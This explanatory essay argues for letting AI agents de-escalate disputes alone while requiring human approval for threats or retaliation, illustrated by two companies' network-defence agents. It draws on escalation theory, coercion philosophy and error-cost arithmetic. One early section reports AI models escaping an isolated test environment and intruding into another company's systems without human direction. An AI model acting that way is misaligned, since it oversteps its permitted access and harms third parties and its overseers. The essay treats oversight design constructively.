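# Letting AI agents de-escalate on their own while humans approve escalation

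## What an asymmetric approval rule is and what it is meant to prevent

An asymmetric approval rule lets an AI agent reduce the intensity or scope of a dispute on its own, but requires human approval for any step that increases either. The agent may pause, withdraw a demand, or concede something the other side wants without asking. It must get approval before making a threat, carrying out a reprisal, or using coercion, and if no human answers, it does not take the step. The label is descriptive, and the parts of the idea come from separate fields, including software engineering, nuclear command, and the study of why wars start.

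An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as running commands or sending messages, with little or no human help. Companies now give agents access to systems and credentials that only people used to control, as Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking* describes. Some of that access lets an agent damage somebody else's property. When two companies run such agents, a fault at one can set off a reaction at the other before anyone at either company knows about it. An asymmetric approval rule is meant to keep that reaction from escalating into a conflict that neither company chose.

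### Two companies and a burst of bad traffic

Suppose a payments company and an online retailer each use an agent to defend their networks. The payments company handles the retailer's card transactions, so their systems exchange messages all day. One night, the payments company's agent detects enough malformed requests from the retailer's machines to crash a server. The retailer's agent may have malfunctioned, an intruder may have taken it over, or someone at the retailer may have told it to probe for weaknesses. These causes can look much the same to the payments company's agent.

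Under the rule, the payments agent may isolate its own affected machines immediately. It may also slow its requests to the retailer, pause a job, or withdraw an earlier demand that the retailer change its software by morning. It needs approval to threaten the retailer, disable the retailer's servers, or cut off the card processing the retailer depends on. Most acts are easy to classify, but a few are not. For example, isolating the machine that handles the retailer's payments protects the agent's company but stops the retailer from trading.

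Something similar to the accidental version of this story happened in 2026, when OpenAI's models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Mondaq notes that no malicious human appears to have started the intrusion and that, according to reports, nobody directed it step by step. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) raises the related legal problem that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

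Human approval does not make an action legal. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computer systems, and IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) describes it as barring indiscriminate "hack back" by private firms. A manager at the payments company who approved disabling the retailer's servers might be approving a crime.

The US government has since created an exception similar to the asymmetric rule. On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing federal agencies to authorise vetted private companies to attack foreign criminal hacking groups. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains that until then companies had to defend themselves but could not lawfully strike back. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* sets out the conditions. Officials at both the Department of Justice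 and the Department of Homeland Security must approve each package of operations in writing. The company must stop immediately, and notify the Department of Justice, if an operation inadvertently targets a US person or US infrastructure or goes beyond the approved parameters. Like the asymmetric rule, the memorandum requires approval to start but not to stop. However, it governs companies, whatever tools they use, and it makes stopping a duty where the asymmetric rule only permits it. The exception would not help the payments company either, because the retailer is not a foreign criminal hacking group.

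### What engineers mean by "escalate"

Strategists use "escalate" to mean hitting back, while people who build agents use it in nearly the opposite sense. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that routes a decision to a higher authority and suspends the agent until that authority responds. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the agent halts, describes the action it intended, names the rule that triggered the halt, explains its reasoning about whether the action was permissible, and hands the decision to a human.

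Here, escalation always means an act that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict, and de-escalation means an act that lowers either. Passing a decision to a person is called *referring it to a human*. The payments agent must refer the decision to a human before it escalates a conflict.

Engineers already have rules for when an agent should refer a decision to a human, but those rules tend not to depend on whether the action escalates or de-escalates a conflict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a compact rule in which the agent refers a decision if its estimated probability of success falls below a set threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or the cost exceeds an autonomous spending limit. Under this rule, the payments agent could send a threat without human review, because it can be nearly certain of delivering the message, can retract it with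 a second one, and spends nothing to send it. The agent would need approval to withdraw a large claim for compensation, because that would exceed the spending limit. The asymmetric rule would instead require approval for the threat and let the agent withdraw the claim on its own, which ought to make a finance director uneasy.

The rule also gives the agent less discretion about when to ask for approval. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes human checkpoints at high-stakes steps from referrals that depend on the agent judging that it needs help. Approval for escalation is a checkpoint, so the agent may not decide that a threat is too small to mention. It still has to recognise the threat, which is harder than it sounds.

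### Principals, approvers and the loop

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here the payments company. The *approver* is the human whose consent the agent needs before it escalates, perhaps the security manager on night duty. One person may be both in a small firm, but in a large one the approver may know a lot about servers and very little about what the retailer's business is worth. The asymmetric rule requires a human approver, though some engineering designs allow other kinds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture*, for example, lets a more authorised agent or an automated workflow decide.

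A human is "in the loop" when an action waits for their decision, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. Under the asymmetric rule, the payments company has a human in the loop for escalation and, at most, on the loop for de-escalation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies agents by the role their user plays and makes a similar distinction between an approver, who signs off on consequential actions, and an observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

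One agent can operate under both arrangements because developers can choose how much autonomy it has separately from how capable it is. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a scale of autonomy. At level A2, an agent takes consequential action only after human approval or an equivalent external confirmation, while at A3 it acts alone within a bounded authority. The payments agent would operate at A3 when it de-escalates and at A2 when it escalates.

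Having a human somewhere in the process is not enough, though. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls "human in the loop" too thin a phrase and asks for staff who can reject a model's output without breaking the workflow, a record of what shaped that output, automatic review of high-consequence cases, and no direct path from model output to coercive action. For the payments company, the lack of a direct path matters most. If its agent already holds the credentials needed to disable the retailer's servers, only the agent's good behaviour keeps it from acting without approval. The system can prevent this by releasing those credentials only after the manager agrees.

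### Spirals and deterrence

Approval could also depend on an action's cost or reversibility, but the reason for basing it on whether the action escalates a conflict comes from the study of war. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Columbia political scientist Robert Jervis examined two opposed accounts of how conflicts grow, now called the spiral model and the deterrence model. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, defines both briefly.

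In the spiral model, one side punishes the other in the false belief that this will improve the other's behaviour. The punished side becomes angry or frightened, and widens its aims or becomes more willing to use force. The first side concludes that it punished too mildly and punishes harder. Two sides with only minor differences can end up at war this way. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* traces the rational basis of the model to what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which many of the measures a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe.

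Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, uses the Korean War to show how people who know their own intentions are peaceful expect everyone else to know it too. In 1950, as American troops moved toward the Yalu River, on China's border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger that China would intervene, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. China did intervene, and American leaders, still convinced that it had had no cause for alarm, attributed this to unremitting hostility.

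In the deterrence model, one side makes a concession, expecting better behaviour. The other side believes its threats worked, so it makes more threats and demands. When the first side finally stands firm, the other doesn't believe it and goes too far. The usual example is Hitler. Britain and France gave way to him over Czechoslovakia in 1938, and in the summer of 1939 he still doubted that Britain would fight.

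Neither war is a clear example. Jervis thinks the Second World War would have happened even if each side had understood the other correctly, since both preferred fighting to the concessions that peace would have required. He also warns that rising hostility is not always a spiral. Japan and the United States exchanged threats and sanctions through the 1930s and often misread each other, but their goals in China were incompatible from the start. Likewise, a pause will not change the minds of the retailer's managers if they really do want to cripple the payments company.

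A spiral can also grow without much misreading. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera separates spirals by cause and argues that they need different remedies. In one type, a state knowingly takes protective measures that also endanger others. A human approver who fully understood the situation might still consent to such measures.

If the payments agent knew what the retailer intended, the two models would lead it to much the same response. Jervis describes the argument between their supporters as mainly a dispute about the adversary's intentions. When those intentions are unknown, the models differ on which mistake to avoid. Under the spiral model, the danger is *false escalation*, which means hitting back at something accidental or harmless and so creating an enemy. The safe default is then to isolate the machines and wait. Under the deterrence model, the danger is a *missed response*,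 which means leaving a hostile act unanswered and so inviting the next, and the safe default is to threaten or retaliate.

According to the MIT notes, the choice should depend on whether the other side is an aggressor and knows it, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether getting what it demands would make it even stronger. Traffic logs might help in judging the retailer's strength, but they contain almost nothing about its aims. A manager could call the retailer and ask, which is perhaps the clearest reason to involve a person.

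Jervis attributes spirals to the error of ignoring how one's own precautions look to the other side. One of his examples is an argument by Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defence, that the United States should arm when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because it would need the weapons if the Russians were aggressive and would only have wasted money if they were not. An agent that disables a server "just in case" makes the same error. Jervis judges that states, on balance, overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threats are dramatic and cooperative acts pass almost unnoticed. That supports requiring human approval for escalation, but his judgement is about governments and drawn from diplomatic history, and an AI model may not share the bias. If cooperative acts are easy to miss, the retailer may also not notice when the payments agent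 holds back.

Under such uncertainty, he advised choosing policies that combine firmness with reassurance and will not fail disastrously if their assumptions turn out wrong. He added that neither decision-makers nor academics had fully worked out how to do this. The asymmetric rule is one attempt. The agent follows the spiral model in the first minutes, and the approver can still follow the deterrence model afterwards.

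### Four ways to divide the authority

The payments company could place the approval requirement in any of four ways.

| Approval required for | What the agent may do alone | Mistake it mainly guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions | Observe, analyse and propose | Any harmful act by the agent | Even a pause has to wait |
| Neither direction | Back down or hit back | Delay | Two agents can fight at machine speed |
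| Escalation only (the asymmetric rule) | Pause, withdraw or concede | False escalation | Slow answers to real attacks; cheap concessions |
| Concessions only | Refuse, threaten or retaliate | Giving too much away | Nothing checks a spiral |

Ordinary commerce often uses something like the rule in the last row, even though that rule may look perverse. Sales staff can refuse a discount on their own authority but need a manager's permission to offer one. Negotiators may hold firm without asking anyone but have to call head office before they concede anything, and needing that approval can be a bargaining advantage. The comparison is loose, since refusing a discount is much milder than threatening a customer. Still, a business that sells things worries first about losing money a little at a time, and an unnecessary refusal usually loses it one deal. The payments company could lose far more from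 an unnecessary attack on the retailer's servers. An agent that both negotiates contracts and defends a network may need a different rule from the table for each job.

A company that picks the asymmetric rule needs to know how much damage the bad traffic will do while the agent waits for a human. It also needs to know how much the retailer, or an intruder on the retailer's machines, can extract from an agent that can back down on its own but needs approval to retaliate. Finally, it needs to know whether the manager who gets the request at three in the morning will weigh it or just press yes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls this last problem rubber stamping and lists it among the questions its approver role leaves open.

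## What counts as escalation, a concession or a pause

An agent can follow the asymmetric approval rule only if it can tell, before it acts, whether the act will raise or lower the intensity or scope of the dispute. Military strategists have sorted acts this way since the Cold War, and philosophers have worked on the closely related problem of how to tell a threat from an offer. Neither group has a test that settles every case, and an agent is likely to misjudge the kinds of acts they disagree about.

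### The escalation ladder

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn arranged the moves available to two hostile powers on a ladder of 44 rungs. According to Prospect, the lowest rungs are diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations, and the top one is all-out nuclear war. Kahn meant the ladder as a list of options. In a passage reprinted by the Hudson Institute, the think tank he helped found, he says that many paths lead from a small crisis to all-out war and that nobody has to follow any of them. Strategists still use such ladders, and Kenneth Payne gave AI models one with 30 options in a simulated crisis.

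Kahn's ladder mostly tracks intensity. HCSS, a Dutch centre for strategic studies, calls a rise in intensity vertical escalation and adds horizontal escalation, in which a conflict spreads to a new place, time or domain. If the payments agent goes from slowing the retailer's requests to blocking them, it escalates vertically. If it complains to the retailer's bank or holds up an unrelated contract, it escalates horizontally, even if the complaint is polite. The asymmetric rule requires approval for both.

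Under the HCSS definition, a change in one state's behaviour is an escalation if at least one other state thinks it crosses a threshold, so the classification depends partly on someone else's opinion. Kahn had the same difficulty. His list, partly reprinted in Arms Control Wonk (2009), includes "threat intended or perceived" alongside damage and effort. The payments agent may know what it intends, but it has to guess what the retailer's staff will perceive.

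A line that both sides can see reduces guessing. Kahn valued the line between using and not using nuclear weapons partly because it was so easy to define and understand, and he warned that people can rarely restore such a line once someone has broken it. For a company, "never touch a machine that belongs to someone else" is a similarly clear line, whereas two companies would draw the line for "respond proportionately" in different places.

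The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* objects that states sometimes act in ways that move them neither up nor down the escalation ladder. The payments company, for example, might hire an outside firm to examine its logs, which could calm the dispute or look like the first step toward a lawsuit. An agent that can only label acts as escalation or de-escalation will force such an act into one of those categories. The rule therefore needs a default for acts the agent can't classify, and the cautious default is to refer them to a human.

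A step down is not always friendly. Kahn's example is Hitler, who avoided provoking the British after the fall of France in 1940 because he hoped to weaken their will to fight on. Kahn also pointed out that an agreement usually takes two sides, even though one side can start a quarrel alone. So the payments agent can reduce its own side's activity without asking anyone, but it can't be sure that doing so will reduce the conflict.

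### Worse off than what?

Threats and offers can both take the form "I will do this if and only if you do that." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual way of telling them apart, which is to compare the outcome the other person likes less with what would have happened without the proposal. If that outcome is worse, the proposal is a threat. A robber who says he will hurt a passer-by if she keeps her valuables is making a threat, because people normally keep their valuables without being hurt. A travel agent who says there will be no holiday if the customer doesn't pay is making an offer, because people don't normally get free holidays.

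Some proposals combine a threat with an offer, and philosophers call them throffers. The payments agent might tell the retailer that it will cut the retailer's fees if the bad traffic stops and disconnect the retailer if it doesn't. Under this method a throffer counts as a threat, because carrying out the threatened part would leave the other side worse off than when it started. The agent would need approval for the whole message, including the concession.

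The situation used for comparison is called the baseline. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in his 1969 essay "Coercion", described it as the normal or expected course of events. "Expected" can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, quotes the case Nozick used to show the difference. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does something for him. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, because the slave gains, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen.

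Nozick used whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten. Michael Gorr went further and let the recipient's preferences decide in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that most customers would prefer free electricity, so on this view a utility that cuts off people who don't pay would be coercing them. Alan Wertheimer instead asks whether the proposal would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means asking whether it would violate their rights. He adds that a threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

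Harry Frankfurt thought that Nozick's normal course of events was too unstable to use. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on his view, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were last week, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which roughly means removing the proposer's contribution and seeing what remains. He still counted it as a threat when a supplier withholds goods from a buyer who depends on them.

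### When a pause is a sanction

Suppose the payments company sends the retailer a free fraud score for every order, and the company's agent stops sending the scores after the bad traffic arrives. Against the predictive baseline, this is a sanction, because the retailer loses scores it expected to keep getting. If no contract promises the scores, the retailer was never entitled to them, so against the moral baseline the agent has only paused a favour. Without the payments company there would be no scores, so the subtraction baseline gives the same answer as the moral one, unless the retailer has come to depend on the scores.

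Nozick had a similar pair of cases. In one, an addict's regular dealer says he will sell today only if the addict beats someone up. In the other, a stranger makes the same proposal. Nozick held that the regular dealer was making a threat, because the addict could normally buy from him, and that the stranger was making an offer. Another handout from the same course, *Coercion* (2026), argues that the regular dealer has only changed his terms. It compares him to a shop that raises the price of bread well above inflation, which may be a bad offer but isn't a threat.

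The dispute matters less to a company than to a philosopher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. Philosophers usually want to know whether a victim is to blame for what they did or whether their consent was valid, while the payments company wants to know whether an act might provoke the retailer. People resent losing what they were used to or what someone promised them, so the company can tell its agent to refer to a human any act that would leave the retailer below either baseline. Gorr's preference baseline is no use here, because nearly every act disappoints somebody.

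This choice makes the agent ask for approval too often. It would refer the fraud scores to a human, and a price rise it had planned for months. Applying the test only during a dispute would remove most of the unnecessary requests.

Nozick's account also doesn't suit an approval rule in two ways. He held that coercion occurs only if the target gives in, but an agent has to classify its act before anyone reacts. He also limited coercion to proposals, which leaves out plain force. Other philosophers, including Scott Anderson, treat threats and force as two methods of the same activity. The rule has to do the same, because an agent that disconnects the retailer without warning has made no proposal but has done more harm than one that only threatened to.

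A suspension's severity depends on its length, any demand attached to it, and the retailer's alternatives. Ten minutes without card processing at night would lose the retailer few sales, but three days would lose it a great many. If the payments company promises to restore service once the malformed requests stop, it is asking for something the retailer should be doing anyway, but if it also requires the retailer to drop an old claim, it is using the outage as leverage. David Zimmerman describes a destitute man on an island whose only employer offers him a pittance while preventing anyone from building boats. Zimmerman considers the offer coercive because the employer is the reason the man has nothing better. Similarly, if the payments company's contract forbids the retailer from using another card processor, even a short suspension is closer to coercion than it looks.

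### Warnings and preparations

The payments agent might want to tell the retailer, "If this continues, our security manager will probably disconnect you." Nozick separated threats from warnings using an employer who says he will close the business if his workers elect a union. The employer is threatening them if he would rather stay open but commits himself to closing to scare them, and warning them if he would close anyway and says so only to inform them. The case is harder if he would close anyway but says so to influence the vote. Nozick leaned toward calling that a warning, because the wish to influence the workers explains only why he announces the closure, not why he would close.

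The agent cannot apply this test because it would have to know the manager's reasons for something she has not yet decided to do. American labour law has a cruder test that works better. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing*, also from 1969, the Supreme Court allowed employers to predict consequences of unionising that were beyond their control, if they based the prediction on objective facts, but not to threaten consequences they would bring about themselves. One company president in the case had told his workers that a long strike in 1952 had almost put the firm out of business and that another could close the plant. The Court upheld a finding that this was a threat.

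By that standard, "your requests will crash our server within the hour" is a warning that the agent can send alone. A forecast of what the manager will do needs approval, however accurate it is, because she is on the agent's own side and controls the outcome. The handout on Nozick notes that a successful bluff also coerces people, so a threat needs approval even if the agent can't carry it out. As a safeguard, the company might withhold the credentials needed to disable the retailer's servers, but the agent could still threaten to disable them.

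Defensive preparation can also be mistaken for an attack. The agent may want to scan the retailer's network to find which machines are sending the bad requests. An attacker would begin with the same scan, and the retailer's security software would probably report it as an attack. The agent can copy logs, change passwords and wake the night manager without approval, because these happen inside the payments company, where the retailer doesn't see them. It should ask a human before any preparation that the retailer could observe and that would also be useful for an attack.

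### Concessions that should not be free

Suppose an intruder on the retailer's machines offers to stop the traffic in return for an administrator's password. Handing it over might well end the incident, so under a rule based only on whether an action escalates or de-escalates, it counts as a concession and the agent may make it. The company can change the password a minute later, but it can't recover whatever the intruder copied in that minute. The concession may also give the intruder the means for a worse attack. A spending cap wouldn't prevent it, because the agent spends no money by giving up a password.

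Concessions differ in how much they give up. If the agent withdraws a claim but keeps the right to bring it again, the company loses some time, whereas if the agent waives the claim, the company loses it for good. Both would look like backing down in a log of the agent's actions.

Some concessions give away things that belong to other people. The retailer might demand a rival shop's sales figures, or ask the payments company to stop flagging suspicious orders, which would leave cardholders to bear the fraud. Granting either request would please the retailer and calm the dispute. Britain and France gained a few months of peace in much this way in 1938, by conceding territory that belonged to Czechoslovakia. A rule based only on the effects on the two disputing parties would count such concessions as de-escalation, which is a serious defect if the rule is meant to limit harm.

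### Is it safe to stop?

The rule lets an agent pause without asking, on the assumption that stopping does little harm. Nuclear engineers make a similar assumption about reactors. A reactor's protection system shuts it down automatically when readings go out of range, in many designs by cutting power to the magnets that hold up the control rods, which then fall into the core. Operators must decide to restart the reactor.

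A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after a successful shutdown, because its fuel keeps producing heat. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but their cores melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the power surged and the reactor exploded. The control rods had graphite sections attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. As the rods came down from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs neutrons, and graphite in that type of reactor helps the reaction along, so the shutdown first increased power at the bottom of the core. Soviet engineers had seen this effect in tests at another plant in 1983.

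Pressing the shutdown button made a dangerous situation worse, but only because the operators had already withdrawn nearly all the rods and were running the reactor at very low power, where extra steam drove the power up further. It would therefore go too far to say that the button caused the accident. How much of the surge had begun before they pressed it is still disputed.

In China's stock market, the expectation of a trading halt caused harm. From January 2016, a 5 per cent move in the main share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first trading day, 4 January. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after it opened, and the regulator suspended the system that evening. Investors who feared being locked in had hurried to sell as the index approached the limit, which economists call the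 magnet effect.

The circuit breaker was not the main reason for the fall, as the regulator said when it withdrew the system. Investors were also worried about a weaker currency and about large shareholders selling once a ban on their sales expired, and prices kept falling later in January without any halts. But the design was poor, because with only two percentage points between the limits, trading could barely resume before it stopped again. American exchanges first pause trading at a 7 per cent fall and close for the day only at 20 per cent.

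These cases give the payments company a reason to test each kind of stop before letting the agent use it. An agent that halts a batch of card payments halfway through may leave some customers charged twice and others not charged at all. If the retailer's agent learns that service stops at a certain error rate, it may submit as many orders as it can just before that point, which makes the stop more likely.

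### Direction or reversibility

The approval rules engineers already use sort actions by risk and reversibility rather than by whether they escalate or de-escalate a dispute. The AI governance framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and boundaries set by the user. OpenAI designed Operator, its web-browsing agent, to ask before any action with real-world consequences and to work on sensitive sites such as email only while the user watches. Neither has a separate trigger for escalation, although a company could add one as a user-defined boundary.

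The two ways of sorting agree about many acts and disagree about some important ones.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **De-escalates** | Pausing a job, or withdrawing a demand that the company can renew. *Both criteria let the agent act alone.* | Handing over a password, or waiving a claim for good. *Direction lets the agent act alone; reversibility requires approval.* |
| **Escalates** | Blocking the retailer for ten minutes, or making a threat that the agent can retract. *Direction requires approval; reversibility lets the agent act alone.* | Wiping the retailer's servers. *Both criteria require approval.* |

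Reversibility is clearly the better guide to the password. The agent can retract a threat but can't make the retailer forget it, so direction works better for threats. In principle, a threat may count as irreversible for that reason, which would make one criterion enough. In practice, engineers tend to judge reversibility by whether they can restore a system to its earlier state, and that leaves out the retailer's opinion of the payments company. Asking about direction separately makes somebody consider that opinion.

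Since each criterion catches mistakes that the other misses, the company should require approval when *either* calls for it. The agent then acts alone only in the top-left box. This gives it much less freedom than the simple version of the asymmetric rule, which lets it concede anything.

### A workable test

Adding size and third parties gives the agent four questions to answer before it acts. It refers the act to a human if any answer is yes or if it can't tell.

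1. Would the act leave the opponent worse off than it was before the dispute, or worse off than it is entitled to be, or suggest that the agent's side might do this?
2. Would the company need the opponent's help to undo the act?
3. Would the act cost more money or time than a limit that the company has set?
4. Would anyone outside the dispute lose something?

The second question is stricter than "can it be undone?" A refund can reverse a payment, but only if the retailer agrees, so a payment fails. A pause passes because the company can end it whenever it likes.

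| Act by the payments agent | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses its own overnight report | Agent | Nobody else loses anything |
| Says that the retailer's requests will crash a server | Agent | The agent's side doesn't control the outcome |
| Says that its manager will disconnect the retailer | Human | It suggests a harm that its own side controls |
| Withdraws a small demand but keeps the right to renew it | Agent | The company can restore the demand alone |
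| Stops the free fraud scores | Human | The retailer loses something it was used to |
| Hands over a password | Human | The company can't recover what the other side copies |
| Shares a rival shop's sales figures | Human | The rival loses |

Isolating the machine that carries the retailer's payments leaves the retailer worse off and stops its customers from paying, so under the test a human must approve it. But if the agent waits and the machine crashes, the payments stop anyway, perhaps for longer. The company can handle this case with a *pre-authorised response*, a specific escalatory act that a human has approved in advance for specified conditions. The manager might agree during working hours that the agent may isolate that machine for up to fifteen minutes if its error rate passes a stated level, and that the agent must call her as it does so.

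## The case for the rule from the unequal cost of mistakes

The four-question test picks out the acts that need approval. The reason for requiring approval at all is that the agent can make two opposite mistakes, and one may cost far more than the other. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent often cannot tell an accident from an attack.
2. A false escalation costs more than a missed response.
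3. A second judgment removes more false escalations than it adds missed responses.
4. Making the agent wait before it de-escalates has costs of its own.

The first three claims support requiring human approval for escalation, and the last is a reason not to require it for everything else. Any of them can be false. In particular, which mistake is worse depends on the kind of dispute.

### How sure the agent needs to be

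Let *p* be the probability that the bad traffic is hostile, *S* the cost of a false escalation and *D* the cost of a missed response. If the agent escalates, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*S*. If it holds back, the expected cost is *pD*. Escalating is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*S* is less than *pD*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *D*)

If a false escalation does 100 units of harm and a missed response does 10, the agent should escalate only when it is more than 91% sure that the traffic is hostile. If those figures are swapped, the threshold falls to 9%. Two companies could therefore read the same logs, agree that the chance of an attack is 50%, and both be right even though only one escalates.

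*D* is easy to overestimate because it covers only the harm that escalating would have prevented, which may be a small part of the damage from the attack. Once the payments agent has isolated its own machines, disabling the retailer's servers might not prevent much more harm. But *D* should also include the harm from any later attacks that a firm response would have deterred, which is hard to estimate.

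The formula doesn't require a human. The company could write "91%" into the agent's instructions and do without an approver if the agent's probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 91 in every 100 incidents it rates at 91% are hostile. But serious disputes are rare, so the company may have only a handful of past cases to check this against.

### Accident or attack

Cybersecurity has many examples of people misjudging an attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) distinguishes three errors: seeing an attack when there was none, failing to detect a real one, and blaming the wrong attacker.

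In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had in fact hired the hackers to imitate a Russian attack. Iran made the opposite error when Stuxnet, a computer worm, made centrifuges malfunction at its Natanz nuclear site for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or sabotage by their own people.

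In 1998, the Pentagon at first blamed Iraq for cyberattacks by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq when the teenagers began taking sensitive data from military networks. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there.

Blaming the wrong party can be the most harmful of these errors. If an intruder has taken over the retailer's machines and the payments agent retaliates against the retailer, the agent harms an innocent party and may leave the intruder free to continue. The company then incurs both *S* and *D*.

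But people made all of these errors, with far more time than an agent would have. Uncertainty is a reason for caution whoever makes the decision, but it is a reason to involve a human only if the human knows or can find out something that the agent can't. The night manager may know, for example, that the retailer is releasing new software that evening. But if she has only the agent's summary of the logs, she may do no better than the agent.

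### Which mistake costs more

The payments company has good reasons to fear a false escalation more. It could lose a customer and face a lawsuit, and the retailer's agent might retaliate. If the company's own agent holds back tonight, the manager can often still respond tomorrow, when she knows more. If it disables the retailer's servers, she can restore them tomorrow but can't undo the lost sales or the quarrel.

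Some attacks don't allow that choice. If an intruder is encrypting the company's records, a response in the morning may be useless, and an hour's delay could do more harm than an unjustified quarrel with the retailer. In such cases *D* is the larger of the two, and the argument counts against requiring human approval.

A subtler objection is that the probability of an attack depends on how the company responds to attacks. In the formula, *p* depends only on the traffic, but an attacker who knows that the company waits for near certainty has less to fear. Baliga and his co-authors model several potential attackers facing one defender who sees only imperfect evidence of who attacked. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too. They find that seeking too much certainty about who attacked can weaken deterrence.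 A threshold of 91% may therefore encourage some of the attacks that the company then leaves unanswered.

In their model, however, a defender who can commit to a policy in advance should retaliate more after some kinds of attack but may do best to retaliate less when the evidence about the attacker is especially ambiguous. Their 2019 policy essay, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't. A company could follow that advice by giving the agent pre-authorised responses for unmistakable attacks and requiring human approval for the rest.

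### What a second judgment adds

Economists have studied a similar problem in organisations that choose which projects to fund. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) examine how an organisation's structure combines the errors its members make when they reject good projects or accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level accepts it, while in a polyarchy any one of several people can accept it alone. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

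Under the asymmetric rule, the agent and the manager must both agree to escalate, as in a hierarchy, but either can de-escalate alone, as in a polyarchy.

An example with invented numbers shows how human approval affects the two kinds of mistake. Suppose the payments company has 1,000 incidents, 50 hostile and 950 accidental. The agent proposes escalation in 90% of the hostile cases and 5% of the accidental ones, so it makes 45 justified proposals and 47.5 unjustified ones. If it acted alone, the 47.5 unjustified proposals would become false escalations, and it would miss 5 attacks.

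Now suppose an approver grants 90% of justified requests and 20% of unjustified ones. False escalations fall to 9.5, but the approver also turns down 4.5 justified requests, so missed responses rise to 9.5. The table compares the costs and adds a policy of never escalating.

| | Agent acts alone | Human approves escalation | Nobody escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| False escalations | 47.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
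| Missed responses | 5 | 9.5 | 50 |
| Total cost if *S* = 100 and *D* = 10 | 4,800 | 1,045 | 500 |
| Total cost if *S* = 10 and *D* = 10 | 525 | 190 | 500 |
| Total cost if *S* = 10 and *D* = 100 | 975 | 1,045 | 5,000 |

When a false escalation does ten times as much harm as a missed response, requiring approval cuts the total harm by more than three quarters. When a missed response does ten times as much harm, requiring approval slightly increases the total, because the 4.5 attacks the approver leaves unanswered outweigh the 38 false escalations the approver prevents. With these error rates, the agent should act alone if a missed response does more than about eight times as much harm as a false escalation.

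The column for never escalating is a problem for the rule's supporters. When *S* is 100 and *D* is 10, the case that seems to favour approval most strongly, a complete ban costs less than half as much as asking a human. The approver allows 50 escalations, of which 40.5 (81%) are justified. This is below the 91% threshold, so on average even the approved escalations do more harm than good. To beat the ban, the approver would have to grant fewer than about 8.5% of unjustified requests.

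With these numbers, requiring approval is therefore the best of the three policies when a false escalation is between about an eighth and four times as harmful as a missed response. If it is more harmful than that, the company should forbid the act, and if it is less harmful, the company should let the agent act alone under a pre-authorised response. Other error rates would change those limits. But for any approver who judges better than chance, there is some range of relative harm in which asking is better than always acting on the agent's proposals or never acting on them.

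A payments company might reasonably ban both its agent and its managers from wiping anyone's servers. It might let the agent block a flood of requests for ten minutes on its own, but require human approval for acts such as threatening to suspend a retailer's account.

The example also depends on attacks being rare. If 500 of the 1,000 incidents were hostile, as could happen during a sustained attack, the approver would prevent 20 false escalations but turn down 45 justified requests. Approval would then add more mistakes than it removed, though it might still be worth having if false escalations were harmful enough.

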